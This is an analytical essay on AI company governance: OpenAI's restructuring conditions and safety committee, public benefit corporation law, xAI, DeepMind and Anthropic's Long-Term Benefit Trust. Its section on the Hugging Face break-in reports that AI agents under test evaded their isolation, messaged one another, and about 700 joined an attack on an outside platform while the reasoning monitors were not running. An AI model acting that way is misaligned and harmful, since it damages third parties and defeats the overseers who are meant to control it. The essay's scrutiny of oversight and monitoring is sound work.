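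The committee's chair may not be a director of OpenAI Group, but may attend all of its board meetings. Zico Kolter, the machine learning professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024, has been chair throughout. The conditions also require the company to give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

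### What counts as safety and security

Neither the memorandum nor Delaware's summary defines "safety and security". The memorandum describes the committee's authority partly by referring to a resolution the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024. OpenAI has not published that resolution or the contract with the company. The public wording covers safety practices in "model development and deployment", so it includes tests on unreleased models as well as the decision to release them.

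Many important decisions seem to fall outside it. Not For Private Gain gives the example of lobbying, where commercial interests can easily conflict with the mission. Prices, acquisitions and executive pay are presumably outside it too. On all of these, OpenAI Group's directors apply the ordinary balancing. They could therefore count the cost to stockholders when deciding whether to oppose a law on safety testing, even though the law might affect public safety more than any single release.

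Other decisions are hard to classify. OpenAI agreed to a contract with the Pentagon in February 2026, and Not For Private Gain asks whether the committee reviewed it. The company also has to decide how much computing power to devote to monitoring its models rather than to products. That is a budget decision with large effects on safety, and the directors can consider profit only if they treat it as a budget question rather than a safety question. The public documents name nobody other than a court in San Francisco to settle a dispute over how to classify a decision.

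Leaving the phrase undefined has one advantage, since a detailed list drawn up in 2025 might well have omitted the danger that became most urgent in 2026, AI agents attacking other companies during a test. But OpenAI could publish the resolution and the contract without defining the phrase more narrowly, and outsiders would then at least know what the committee is entitled to approve.

The conditions also require OpenAI Group to publish the charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. The charter includes a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI. According to the coalition Not For Private Gain, an attorney in the Delaware attorney general's office called the publication requirement one of the key concessions. The coalition agrees that it is important but thinks the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate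 of incorporation, which it isn't.

### The same people on two boards

The table shows the Foundation's eleven directors as of October 2026, based on Not For Private Gain's list and the Foundation's later announcement of Paul Christiano's appointment.

| Foundation director | Also a director of OpenAI Group? | Business tie listed by Not For Private Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair of both boards) | Yes | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
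| Sam Altman | Yes | OpenAI's chief executive, with outside investments in its partners and suppliers |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Yes | None |
| Paul Nakasone | Yes | None |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion data-centre fund |
| Nicole Seligman | Yes | None |
| David Vélez | Yes | Runs the bank Nubank, a customer |
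| Robin Vince | Yes | Runs the bank BNY, a customer |
| Zico Kolter | No, non-voting observer | None |
| Paul Christiano | No, non-voting observer | Joined after the list was made |

The nine directors who sit on both boards have different duties on each. At Foundation meetings, they owe their duty to the Foundation, its mission and the public it is meant to benefit. At OpenAI Group meetings, they must also look after stockholders, except on safety and security.

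Suppose OpenAI Group could earn $5 billion from an exclusive deal that is safe but would make its models too expensive for schools in poor countries. The nine people who sit on both boards may weigh the money against the harm and sign the deal as directors of the company. As directors of the Foundation, they then have to ask whether a company board that signs such deals is serving humanity and, if it isn't, replace it, which would mean dismissing themselves.

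In *Our structure*, OpenAI says it kept the overlap so that the mission and commercial success would advance together, and "to avoid fragmented governance". That concern is reasonable, because two separate boards could spend months in dispute while competitors moved ahead. Directors who attend the company's meetings also learn about problems sooner than those who read a summary later, but they can attend without sitting on both boards. Kolter and Christiano do so as observers, without owing stockholders anything.

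If the Foundation needs a majority of its board to remove a company director, it needs six votes, so Kolter and Christiano would have to persuade four of the nine people who sit on both boards. In November 2023, the three independent directors who wanted to dismiss Altman needed only one more vote. Not For Private Gain points out that if most of the Foundation's directors are loyal mainly to the company, the power over appointments chiefly strengthens those directors against large stockholders such as Microsoft. Kolter and Christiano have more influence on the smaller Safety and Security Committee, but any other member is also a director of the company.

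As a modest remedy, the conditions require directors on both boards to take annual training in how their duties differ, given by outside lawyers and OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer. The company's role in the training is a little odd, since these directors are supposed to oversee it independently. A lawyer who worked only for the Foundation would probably help more, but OpenAI has not said whether the Foundation's board has one.

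### The second Foundation-only director

Within a year of the restructuring, the Foundation had to have a second director, besides the committee's chair, who was not on the company's board. Delaware asked for at least two directors who would not serve on the company's board, including the chair. California asked that "at least one current" director of the nonprofit serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI said that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation alone. The most natural reading is that someone already on both boards would leave the company's, which would have cut the number on both from seven to six.

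The number of directors on both boards rose to nine instead. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Vélez and Vince to both boards, and on 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline, it appointed Christiano to its own board only. The share of Foundation directors who also sit on the company's board fell only from 88% to 82%. This clearly satisfies Delaware's version of the condition. It satisfies California's if "current" means anyone who is a director when the year ends. Even the critical *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that OpenAI met the requirement, though it calls this the bare minimum.

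Christiano is a stronger choice than the minimum required, and OpenAI probably wouldn't have picked him if it had wanted a quiet committee. He led the company's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, issued on the day of his appointment, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. He didn't think that the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

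The appointment also came when OpenAI needed good news about safety. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) noted that it followed a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside systems without OpenAI's researchers knowing. One critic, commenting on LessWrong under *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, thought that by joining, Christiano was committing himself not to speak frankly about AI companies. Christiano said that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge it by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He also kept his job as an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but he will now stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of models, so the government has lost some of his help with the work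 that qualified him for the committee.

A separate condition requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent. Independent directors may not be employees or managers, or have any relationship that could compromise their judgement, but the company's board decides who qualifies. Altman is the only employee on the board, so OpenAI easily meets the condition if employment is the only test. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten Foundation directors who served before Christiano joined as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, and all six sit on the company's board. If those ties disqualified them, only three of the company's nine directors would be independent.

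Such ties can also favour caution. A bank has a lot to lose from a cyberattack, and Vince was once chief risk officer of Goldman Sachs. But customers want new models quickly and on favourable terms, and a director whose company depends on OpenAI has a reason to keep a good relationship with its management.

### How the committee has used its power

When the restructuring closed, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence has since appeared. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed models on many other occasions. He also said there had been no pushback.

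Kolter's account, given under oath, is the best evidence that the power works. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The committee is also older than the conditions, and the published extracts don't show whether the two delays came after the restructuring. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that it has not yet asked for a delay that would seriously hurt the company, such as one that lets a rival release first.

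The committee may also lack the people to do more. Its members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the Foundation had any staff to help it oversee the company. The Foundation had hired several people to make grants, but it had no chief executive. Taylor, the Foundation's chair, testified at the trial that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a grant-making organization. He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant to describe the nonprofit's oversight role. Still, his description is strange, because the Foundation's most important remaining power is over safety.

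Critics sometimes overstate what the documents require. The *OpenAI Report Card* describes the memorandum as requiring the Foundation to staff and resource its committee properly. The relevant clause instead requires OpenAI Group to supply what the Foundation reasonably needs, and it doesn't mention the committee. If the Foundation has never asked for staff, the company may not have violated the clause. The responsibility then lies with the Foundation's directors, who have a legal duty to look after the mission with care.

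### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined the attack. Not For Private Gain assembled a timeline from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports, and it shows several points at which the company could have stopped the tests:

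- In May, staff noticed agents that were working on separate tasks leaving messages for one another, but did not understand what this meant.
- On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required".
- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed it and resumed the tests on 7 July.

The attack on Hugging Face then took place over a weekend. OpenAI did not realize that its own agents were responsible until after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. The company has acknowledged that the automated monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on these tests.

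The committee has authority over model development, so it could presumably have ordered the tests stopped in June or kept them from resuming in July. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings, only that the committee is overseeing the investigation. If the members knew and let the tests go on, they badly misjudged the danger. If nobody told them, they had no chance to use their power to intervene. The second seems more likely, because the responders themselves apparently did not see how serious the warnings were.

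The memorandum does little to prevent this. It entitles the committee's chair to the information that OpenAI Group's directors regularly receive, and to anything else they receive about safety and security. The chair therefore has no right to information that managers keep from those directors. The unpublished contract may impose a stricter duty to report incidents, but the public text does not.

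Not For Private Gain cites the break-in as a reason to think that OpenAI may have violated the mission-only rule, and argues that the conditions cover "precisely these types of decisions". But the rule applies only to the company's board and the committee's members, and employees seem to have made the decisions of June and July. Showing a breach would require evidence that directors had considered money in a decision about safety, and no such evidence is public. The critics have a much better case that OpenAI fell short of what the attorneys general wanted from the rule, since staff who ignore warnings in order to keep a test running can do as much damage as directors who put profit first.

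OpenAI was more cautious afterwards. In August it kept a significant number of training and testing jobs paused until they met stricter security standards. These jobs involved Astra, a new model that OpenAI thought might have critical cyber capabilities. Pauses like this are expensive, but OpenAI hasn't said whether the committee ordered them. On 28 August it restarted its largest training run.

The episode also showed that OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, was out of date. The framework sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI had last updated it in April 2025, so it didn't mention the committee's power to halt a release. OpenAI had intended to work out the safeguards for models with critical capabilities before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before the company had done so. In August OpenAI promised to update the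 framework. No restructuring condition requires OpenAI to keep the framework current, although a committee that was supervising safety practices closely would probably have insisted on it.

### The closed safety teams and the mission's wording

The *OpenAI Report Card* gives OpenAI a poor mark for dissolving four safety teams since the restructuring. But by its own account, the four teams (Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness) closed over roughly two years, so at least one closed before the restructuring. The report card also places the end of the Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, right before the break-in. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of press coverage, places it after the break-in, in which case the closure can't have contributed to the failure.

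None of the conditions requires OpenAI to have a particular safety team, so closing one is not a breach. OpenAI reassigned the Preparedness team's duties to other groups. That can work well if the people who build a model also become responsible for its safety, but they may also have a deadline to meet. The change also leaves a part-time committee without an obvious group to question. The head of safety systems had announced his departure days before the break-in. A committee that relies on the company's staff for information has good reason to care about such changes, even though it has no public duty to approve them.

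The conditions keep the nonprofit's mission as its certificate of incorporation stated it at the time of the restructuring, and give OpenAI Group the same mission. The *Report Card* also treats the removal of "safely" from the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings as part of the restructuring, but a tax filing can't amend the certificate. Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, rated OpenAI compliant on the mission condition. The Delaware Department of Justice still describes the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI.

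The wording could nevertheless affect decisions, because directors who must consider only the mission need to know what it is. If they go by the tax filing's shorter version, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, they can weigh the benefits of a faster release against the danger. If the version they used included the word "safely", they would at least know to favor caution when unsure.

### What the critics' audits establish

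In September 2026, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI on each of the 20 conditions.

| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation's power over directors, the committee's power to halt a release |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Notice to the attorneys general, the committee's approval right, training for directors |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The mission-only rule, resources for the Foundation, independence of the company's directors |
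| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest policies and committees of independent directors |
| To be determined | 2 | The second Foundation-only director, the annual public report |

Not For Private Gain has every reason to look for breaches, but it did not rate OpenAI as plainly noncompliant on any condition, which counts in OpenAI's favour. It came closest on the condition about teenagers, where OpenAI had introduced new protections but faced lawsuits and expert criticism that they were inadequate. That condition would be hard to break, because it only says that OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures" to reduce the risks.

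The allegations about the mission-only rule, the Foundation's resources and the directors' independence may be right, but they all depend on facts that OpenAI has not disclosed. The break-in is a good reason to investigate how the directors handle safety, and the lack of visible staff is a good reason to ask what the Foundation has requested, though neither shows what happened in a board meeting.

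For eight of the conditions, the coalition found no sign of a violation and presumed that OpenAI had complied, but outsiders often couldn't detect a violation if there were one. For example, they don't know whether the directors have taken their training, what OpenAI tells the attorneys general at their regular meetings, or whether the contract with the committee is still in force. They also can't confirm that OpenAI has set up the three committees of independent directors that the conditions require.

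In November 2025, Not For Private Gain named five signs that would show whether OpenAI was taking the new structure seriously. Christiano's appointment meets one, the addition of a Foundation director with relevant expertise. By September 2026 the Foundation had not met two others, appointing an independent chief executive and giving the committee visible staff. The fourth was greater openness, including publication of the 2024 resolution on the committee's powers, which was still secret. Only the directors know whether they meet the fifth, which is to take their divided loyalties seriously.

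OpenAI could answer many of these questions in the annual report that the conditions require on its progress toward the mission. By September 2026 it had not published the first report, which was not due for several more weeks. The coalition asked OpenAI to cover eight topics in it, including how often the committee had delayed a model and what the company had told the committee about earlier incidents. The condition requires none of this detail, so a report made up mostly of good news about grants and medical research might well satisfy it.

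The attorneys general have better access than the public. OpenAI must give California a copy of the committee's contract, and senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. Bonta evidently did not learn enough about the break-in through these channels. His office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 29 September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), and in November it sued both the Foundation and the company.

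## Public benefit corporations, with xAI and Google DeepMind as comparisons

OpenAI Group's directors must ignore profit in decisions about safety because two attorneys general insisted on it. The ordinary rules for a public benefit corporation allow directors to put the mission ahead of profit but don't require it, and stockholders can vote to end the arrangement. OpenAI and Anthropic are both under Delaware's version of these rules. Elon Musk's xAI took a similar status in Nevada and dropped it after about a year. DeepMind spent years asking Google for legal independence and never got it.

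### What Delaware law requires

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013. The current law, Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, requires the company's certificate of incorporation to name at least one specific public benefit. This means a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. The effect can be artistic, religious, medical or technological, among other things. Anthropic's promise to develop AI responsibly qualifies easily. The law doesn't require the benefit to be large or measurable.

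Directors must balance the named benefit against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people affected by the company. A balancing decision satisfies their duty if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A decision meets this last test if even one such person would approve it. The directors also owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit, so the mention of humanity in Anthropic's certificate doesn't give anyone a claim against its directors.

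The term "disinterested" also excludes fewer directors than it seems to. Under a 2020 amendment, owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, unless it would in an ordinary company. The executive in the earlier example, who stood to gain $200 million from releasing a risky model, could therefore count as disinterested when voting for the release if her shares were her only stake in it.

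The same amendment made another protection automatic. Companies can generally excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Before 2020, a company had to write into its certificate that failing to balance the three interests was neither disloyal nor in bad faith when the director had no personal stake in the decision. Directors now have this protection unless the certificate removes it (Zeberkiewicz, 2020, *2020 Amendments to the General Corporation Law of the State of Delaware*).

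A Delaware public benefit corporation must send its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. The statement must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards and an assessment of success. But the board chooses both the objectives and the standards, so an AI company could count the safety papers it published and report success on that basis. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it, whereas many other states require both, according to Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020), a law firm's note to clients. The lack of a publication requirement matters less for a listed company, because a statement sent to many thousands of stockholders won't stay private for long.

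### The vote to drop the status

Delaware has twice made it easier to become a public benefit corporation and to stop being one. The first row of the table comes from the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*. The second comes from the wording the legislature struck out in 2020, which appears in its *Chapter 256*.

| Period | Vote needed to take the status | Vote needed to drop it |
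|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2015 | 90% of every class of stock, voting or not | Two-thirds of every class, voting or not |
| 2015 to 2020 | Two-thirds of the voting stock | Two-thirds of the voting stock |
| Since July 2020 | A majority of the voting stock | A majority, unless the certificate requires more |

Suppose a company has 600 voting shares, of which the founders own 330, and 400 non-voting shares that belong to its staff. Under the 2013 rule, the founders needed another 70 voting shares and 267 of the staff's shares to drop public benefit status, so the staff could block the change. The 2015 rule removed the staff's veto but still left the founders 70 votes short. Since 2020 they have needed only 301 votes, fewer than the 330 they own. The board has to propose the change first, but founders with 55% of the votes can normally choose the board.

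Zeberkiewicz explains that the high vote thresholds were meant to protect stockholders, who might have bought into one kind of company and found themselves owning another. The legislature did not lower them to help companies escape their missions. Until 2020, stockholders who opposed a private company's taking the status could also demand that it buy them out at a price set by a court, and few private companies would risk the expense. Removing these obstacles made a public benefit purpose easier to adopt. Veeva Systems, a listed software company, converted in 2021. But a status that is easy to adopt and drop is a poor signal of anyone's aims, for the same reason that nonprofit status is a weak signal if founders expect to escape it.

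A public benefit corporation that wants a firmer commitment has to add its own safeguards. For example, OpenAI Group cannot change its mission without the Foundation's written approval, and Anthropic has added a trust that elects directors.

### Permission and duty

Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance competing interests, and they are allowed, but not required, to put the mission first. Suppose two boards with identical certificates of incorporation are considering the same model, which would bring in $10 billion but slightly raise the risk of a serious cyberattack. If both boards read the test results and discuss them for a day, and then one holds the model back while the other releases it, both have almost certainly obeyed the law.

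The permission still has some value, as a case involving craigslist shows. Craigslist, the classified-advertising website, was an ordinary Delaware company whose two controlling stockholders ran it largely as a community service. They adopted a defence against eBay, a minority stockholder, and argued that it protected that culture. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck the defence down, holding that directors of a for-profit company cannot use such measures to pursue a purpose that openly disregards stockholders' financial interests. Directors of a public benefit corporation have a much better answer to that objection, because the company's certificate of incorporation states its public purpose and the law requires them to weigh it.

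Being a public benefit corporation makes little difference to everyday decisions, because directors of an ordinary company can nearly always justify delaying a dangerous model as being in the company's long-term interests.

*Pathways to AGI* (2026), a history of the leading models, therefore goes too far in claiming that Anthropic's legal structure "made safety an obligation rather than just a marketing narrative". Anthropic's directors must consider responsible development, so they can't ignore safety. But they don't have to put it first, and they have wide discretion over how much to sacrifice for it.

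OpenAI's safety rule is an example of a duty. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said in a statement on the state government's news site (Delaware News, 2025) that OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". If the two boards in the example had been under that rule, neither could have considered the $10 billion. Nevada's law lets a company adopt a similar rule by stating that it gives priority to a specific benefit. Without such a statement, its directors need not rank any interest above another.

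### A takeover offer

Being a public benefit corporation matters most when somebody wants to buy the company. In Ortutay's report for the Associated Press, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. In April 2022 Musk offered about $44 billion, 38% above the share price before he disclosed his stake, so stockholders stood to gain roughly $12 billion. The board adopted a defence against him, then accepted his offer ten days later. When he tried to back out that summer, the board sued to make him pay.

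Gadinis's view that Twitter's directors could not have refused depends on how far the offer exceeded their advisers' valuation. Delaware courts have let boards turn down bids that stockholders might have liked when the directors honestly believed the price was too low. Twitter's directors could hardly have claimed the price was too low, and distrust of the buyer's views on free speech would not have been enough by itself to justify a refusal.

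If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation with healthy public debate as its named benefit, its directors would have had to weigh the $12 billion against the sale's likely effect on users and public debate. Whether they accepted or refused the offer, a court would have asked only whether their decision was informed, disinterested and within the bounds of sound judgement.

A refusal might not have lasted, because stockholders who had missed a 38% gain could have elected new directors, who could then have accepted the next offer or proposed dropping the public benefit status. Ortutay notes that stockholders generally dislike public benefit corporations because the form gives the board more power, but in an ordinary one they still choose the board. A bidder for OpenAI or Anthropic would find a takeover harder because other bodies choose most of the directors.

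*Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, argues that these corporate forms guard against dangers from shareholders, such as lawsuits and activist campaigns, while other groups around a private AI company may endanger its mission more. The events of November 2023 fit this argument. OpenAI's board gave way to pressure from its staff and Microsoft, and a public benefit purpose in the company's certificate of incorporation would not have stopped either of them.

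### How xAI took the status and dropped it

Musk founded xAI in Nevada as an ordinary corporation on 9 March 2023, according to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), from the state's business register. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reports that xAI became a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of the Delaware form, in April 2023. Its stated purpose was to have an overall "material positive impact" on society and the environment. The institute reports that xAI amended its charter again in May 2024 to end that status.

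As written, Nevada's rules are stricter than Delaware's. Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations* requires an annual report that assesses the company against an independent organization's standard. The company's own board prepares the report, so The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* overstates the requirement when it describes an annual assessment by an outsider. xAI was a benefit corporation for about thirteen months, barely long enough for a report to be due.

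Dropping the status requires two-thirds of the votes in every class of stock, including classes that normally have no vote. This is close to Delaware's original rule, yet xAI still dropped its status. A supermajority requirement protects a mission only if enough stockholders want to keep it, and investors in an AI company have little reason to defend a purpose that can only reduce their returns. xAI gave no public reason for the change. It announced in the same month that it had raised $6 billion, but I know of no evidence that the investors asked for the change.

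xAI stopped being a Nevada benefit corporation in May 2024, but hardly anyone outside the company noticed for fifteen months. It called itself one in court in November 2024, when it joined Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its mission, and again in May 2025. CNBC and the campaign group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology reported the change on 25 August 2025. xAI's lawyers may not have known about it. That would be more innocent than deceit, but it would also mean that the status mattered so little inside xAI that nobody thought to tell them it had ended.

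xAI then became part of a much larger company. It merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in early 2026, and Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported the new name that July. In October Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence", according to Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. SpaceX is an ordinary for-profit company, so its directors have no public benefit to balance against its stockholders' interests. If xAI had still been a benefit corporation, a merger that ended the status would have needed the same two-thirds vote of every class.

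### DeepMind's bid for independence

When Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in January 2014, reportedly for about $650 million, the founders sought protection from their new owner by making an ethics board a condition of the sale. In 2019, Hal Hodson reported in the Economist's magazine *1843* that a confidential agreement would put this board in control of DeepMind's core AGI technology if the company ever developed any. Google never published the board's membership, and the board reportedly met only once, in 2015. Musk, reportedly a member, co-founded a competitor, OpenAI, a few months later, which weakened the case for outside overseers.

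The founders then asked for a separate legal structure. Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that they had negotiated with Google for years, and that one of their ideas was a legal structure used by nonprofits. They reasoned that a single company should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. In April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that the talks were over and that a review body made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee its work instead. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and the combined unit became central to Google's products.

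DeepMind had very little to bargain with by then. It had lost £477 million in 2019, and Google had written off about £1.1 billion of its debt. In 2014 the founders could have refused to sell, but after the sale they could only threaten to resign. The ethics board was also a weak safeguard because outsiders didn't know the terms of the agreement behind it, so they couldn't protest if Google stopped honouring it.

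Google has a reasonable defence. It had paid for everything DeepMind built, and its directors had no obvious reason to hand the most valuable part to a body they didn't control. Independence might also have harmed the mission. A separate DeepMind would have needed to raise billions, and OpenAI's history suggests that investors would have pushed it to become more commercial. Inside Google, DeepMind could spend years working on predicting the shapes of proteins, and it released the results for free.

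That leaves a promise that Google can change whenever it likes. Its 2004 prospectus prominently featured the motto "Don't Be Evil", which, as Ortutay points out, was not legally binding. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons, and it did not need a stockholder vote or an attorney general's consent to do so.

### Whether legal form changes what companies do

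*Public Good or Private Gain?*, published on 19 November, compares the three leading developers. Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, wrote it for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Lévesque (2026) concluded that the developers "all ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve any tension in favour of financial interest.

The method is to compare each company's legal structure with its conduct. Lévesque treats the variety of structures, including the three that OpenAI has had in turn, as an opportunity to test whether structure matters. If it does, companies with different structures should behave differently.

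Lévesque thinks they don't because AI is so expensive that companies can't risk offending their investors. Anthropic had raised over $30 billion by September 2025, including $13 billion in a single round, and in the first nine months of 2026 it had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion. In an earlier announcement of the report in *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), she expects stock market listings to weaken the incentive to put the mission first, but also to give activists new openings as shareholders and under securities law.

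The figures show that the companies are under financial pressure, but not how they would have behaved under another legal form. Suppose a public benefit corporation releases ten risky models over several years, and delays three of them by two months each for extra tests that it would have skipped as an ordinary corporation. An observer sees only that the company sold every model it built, not what it would have done as an ordinary corporation. The observer could easily conclude that the legal form had no effect, even though the six months of extra testing might have been very valuable.

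The comparison also covers only three companies, which differ in much more than legal form. Google funds its AI research from advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic have had to keep raising money from investors. That could make Google look more cautious than its legal form would suggest and hide a real benefit of the other two forms. The founders' motives bias the comparison in the opposite direction. People who care about safety are more likely to choose an unusual structure, so their companies should behave better even if the structure does nothing. If they don't behave better despite this advantage, Lévesque's pessimism about the structures looks better supported.

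Comparing OpenAI with itself at different times avoids some of these problems, but OpenAI changed its form because it needed money. By the time it became a public benefit corporation, it needed far more capital and had more competitors than it did as a capped-profit company, which partly explains any difference in its conduct.

The word "any" in Lévesque's conclusion is too strong. Zico Kolter says OpenAI's safety committee has requested delays, and these at least look like tension resolved in favour of safety. If every cautious act counts as long-term self-interest, for instance because a delay protects the company from lawsuits, then no evidence could count against the conclusion. The delays don't show that the public benefit corporation form works, though, because the committee gets its power from the Foundation and the attorneys general.

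I think Lévesque is right about the public benefit corporation form on its own, and the statute is better evidence for this than the three companies are. The statute can't force a company to put its mission first, because it lets directors favor either stockholders or the mission, and lets a majority of the voting stock remove the requirement to weigh the two. xAI, which was a public benefit corporation with no added governance structure, fits this reading. The comparison is much less informative about structures that give somebody other than stockholders the power to choose directors or stop a release.

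A better test would follow many companies that became public benefit corporations after Delaware made it easier in 2020, and compare them with similar companies that did not. It would still be an imperfect guide to AI, since none of the listed public benefit corporations Ortutay mentions (Veeva, the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade) has had to decide whether to withhold a product worth billions of dollars because it might be dangerous.

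## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders' votes

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but its founders did not think this was enough. In 2023, Anthropic explained that directors of such a company may consider the public's interests but answer only to stockholders, who alone can elect, remove or sue them. Its remedy is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no part of the company and have the right to elect four of its seven directors. When Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, its seven co-founders received 50.1% of the general stockholder vote, which lets them choose the other three directors. The trust's directors can outvote the founders' directors only if all four seats are filled and the four agree. The founders and employees together can also overrule the trust.

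### A trust without beneficiaries

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, a form that Delaware law allows. Its trustees must pursue an aim, whereas the trustees of an ordinary trust hold property for particular people, who can complain if the trustees neglect them. The lawyers who drafted Anthropic's trust explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the company can enforce the trust's terms, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough.

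The trust's aim is the same as Anthropic's, so the trustees must make sure the company strikes the balance the law already requires of its directors. They therefore have no duty to put safety first, whereas OpenAI Group's directors may not consider profit at all when deciding safety questions. If Anthropic's directors approved a slightly risky and very profitable model, the trustees could properly conclude that the balance was fair. The trustees' main advantage as overseers is that they hold no equity.

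Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments, but management has no veto. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the final prospectus also requires them to give advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee, which includes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on that committee, but according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company".

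The trustees can ask the company for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. It must also tell the trust in advance about certain major steps. A pseudonymous LessWrong essay gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares (loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*). On paper, these rights are good, and broader than those in the public terms for the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. But the right to request information helps only if trustees know there is something to ask about. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's own staff saw the warning signs and misread them, and a part-time trustee would hardly have done better.

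Anthropic introduced the trust's power over the board gradually. The trust was to elect one of five directors in 2023, then two, then three as time passed or the company raised more money, giving it a majority within four years. Anthropic thought that a young company works best with few overseers and needs more checks as its effects on society grow. It expected the trust to deal with extreme events and leave ordinary business alone. For example, the trust could make sure that leaders had reason to test for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market. The company called the arrangement an experiment that it was not ready to recommend to others.

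### Trustees, directors and empty seats

Of the five original trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was still serving at the listing. (Another of the five was Paul Christiano, who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.) Shah's colleagues were:

- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in July.
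- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported his appointment on 21 October, five days before Anthropic filed its prospectus.

The fifth place was vacant.

None of the four made a career in AI safety, although the prospectus lists it first among the kinds of expertise trustees are meant to have. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Bernanke's experience of the 2008 financial crisis is relevant to a trust meant for extreme events, and Stubbs can surely follow a technical argument. But if no trustee can judge whether a test result is alarming, the trust has to rely on Anthropic's staff or hire its own experts.

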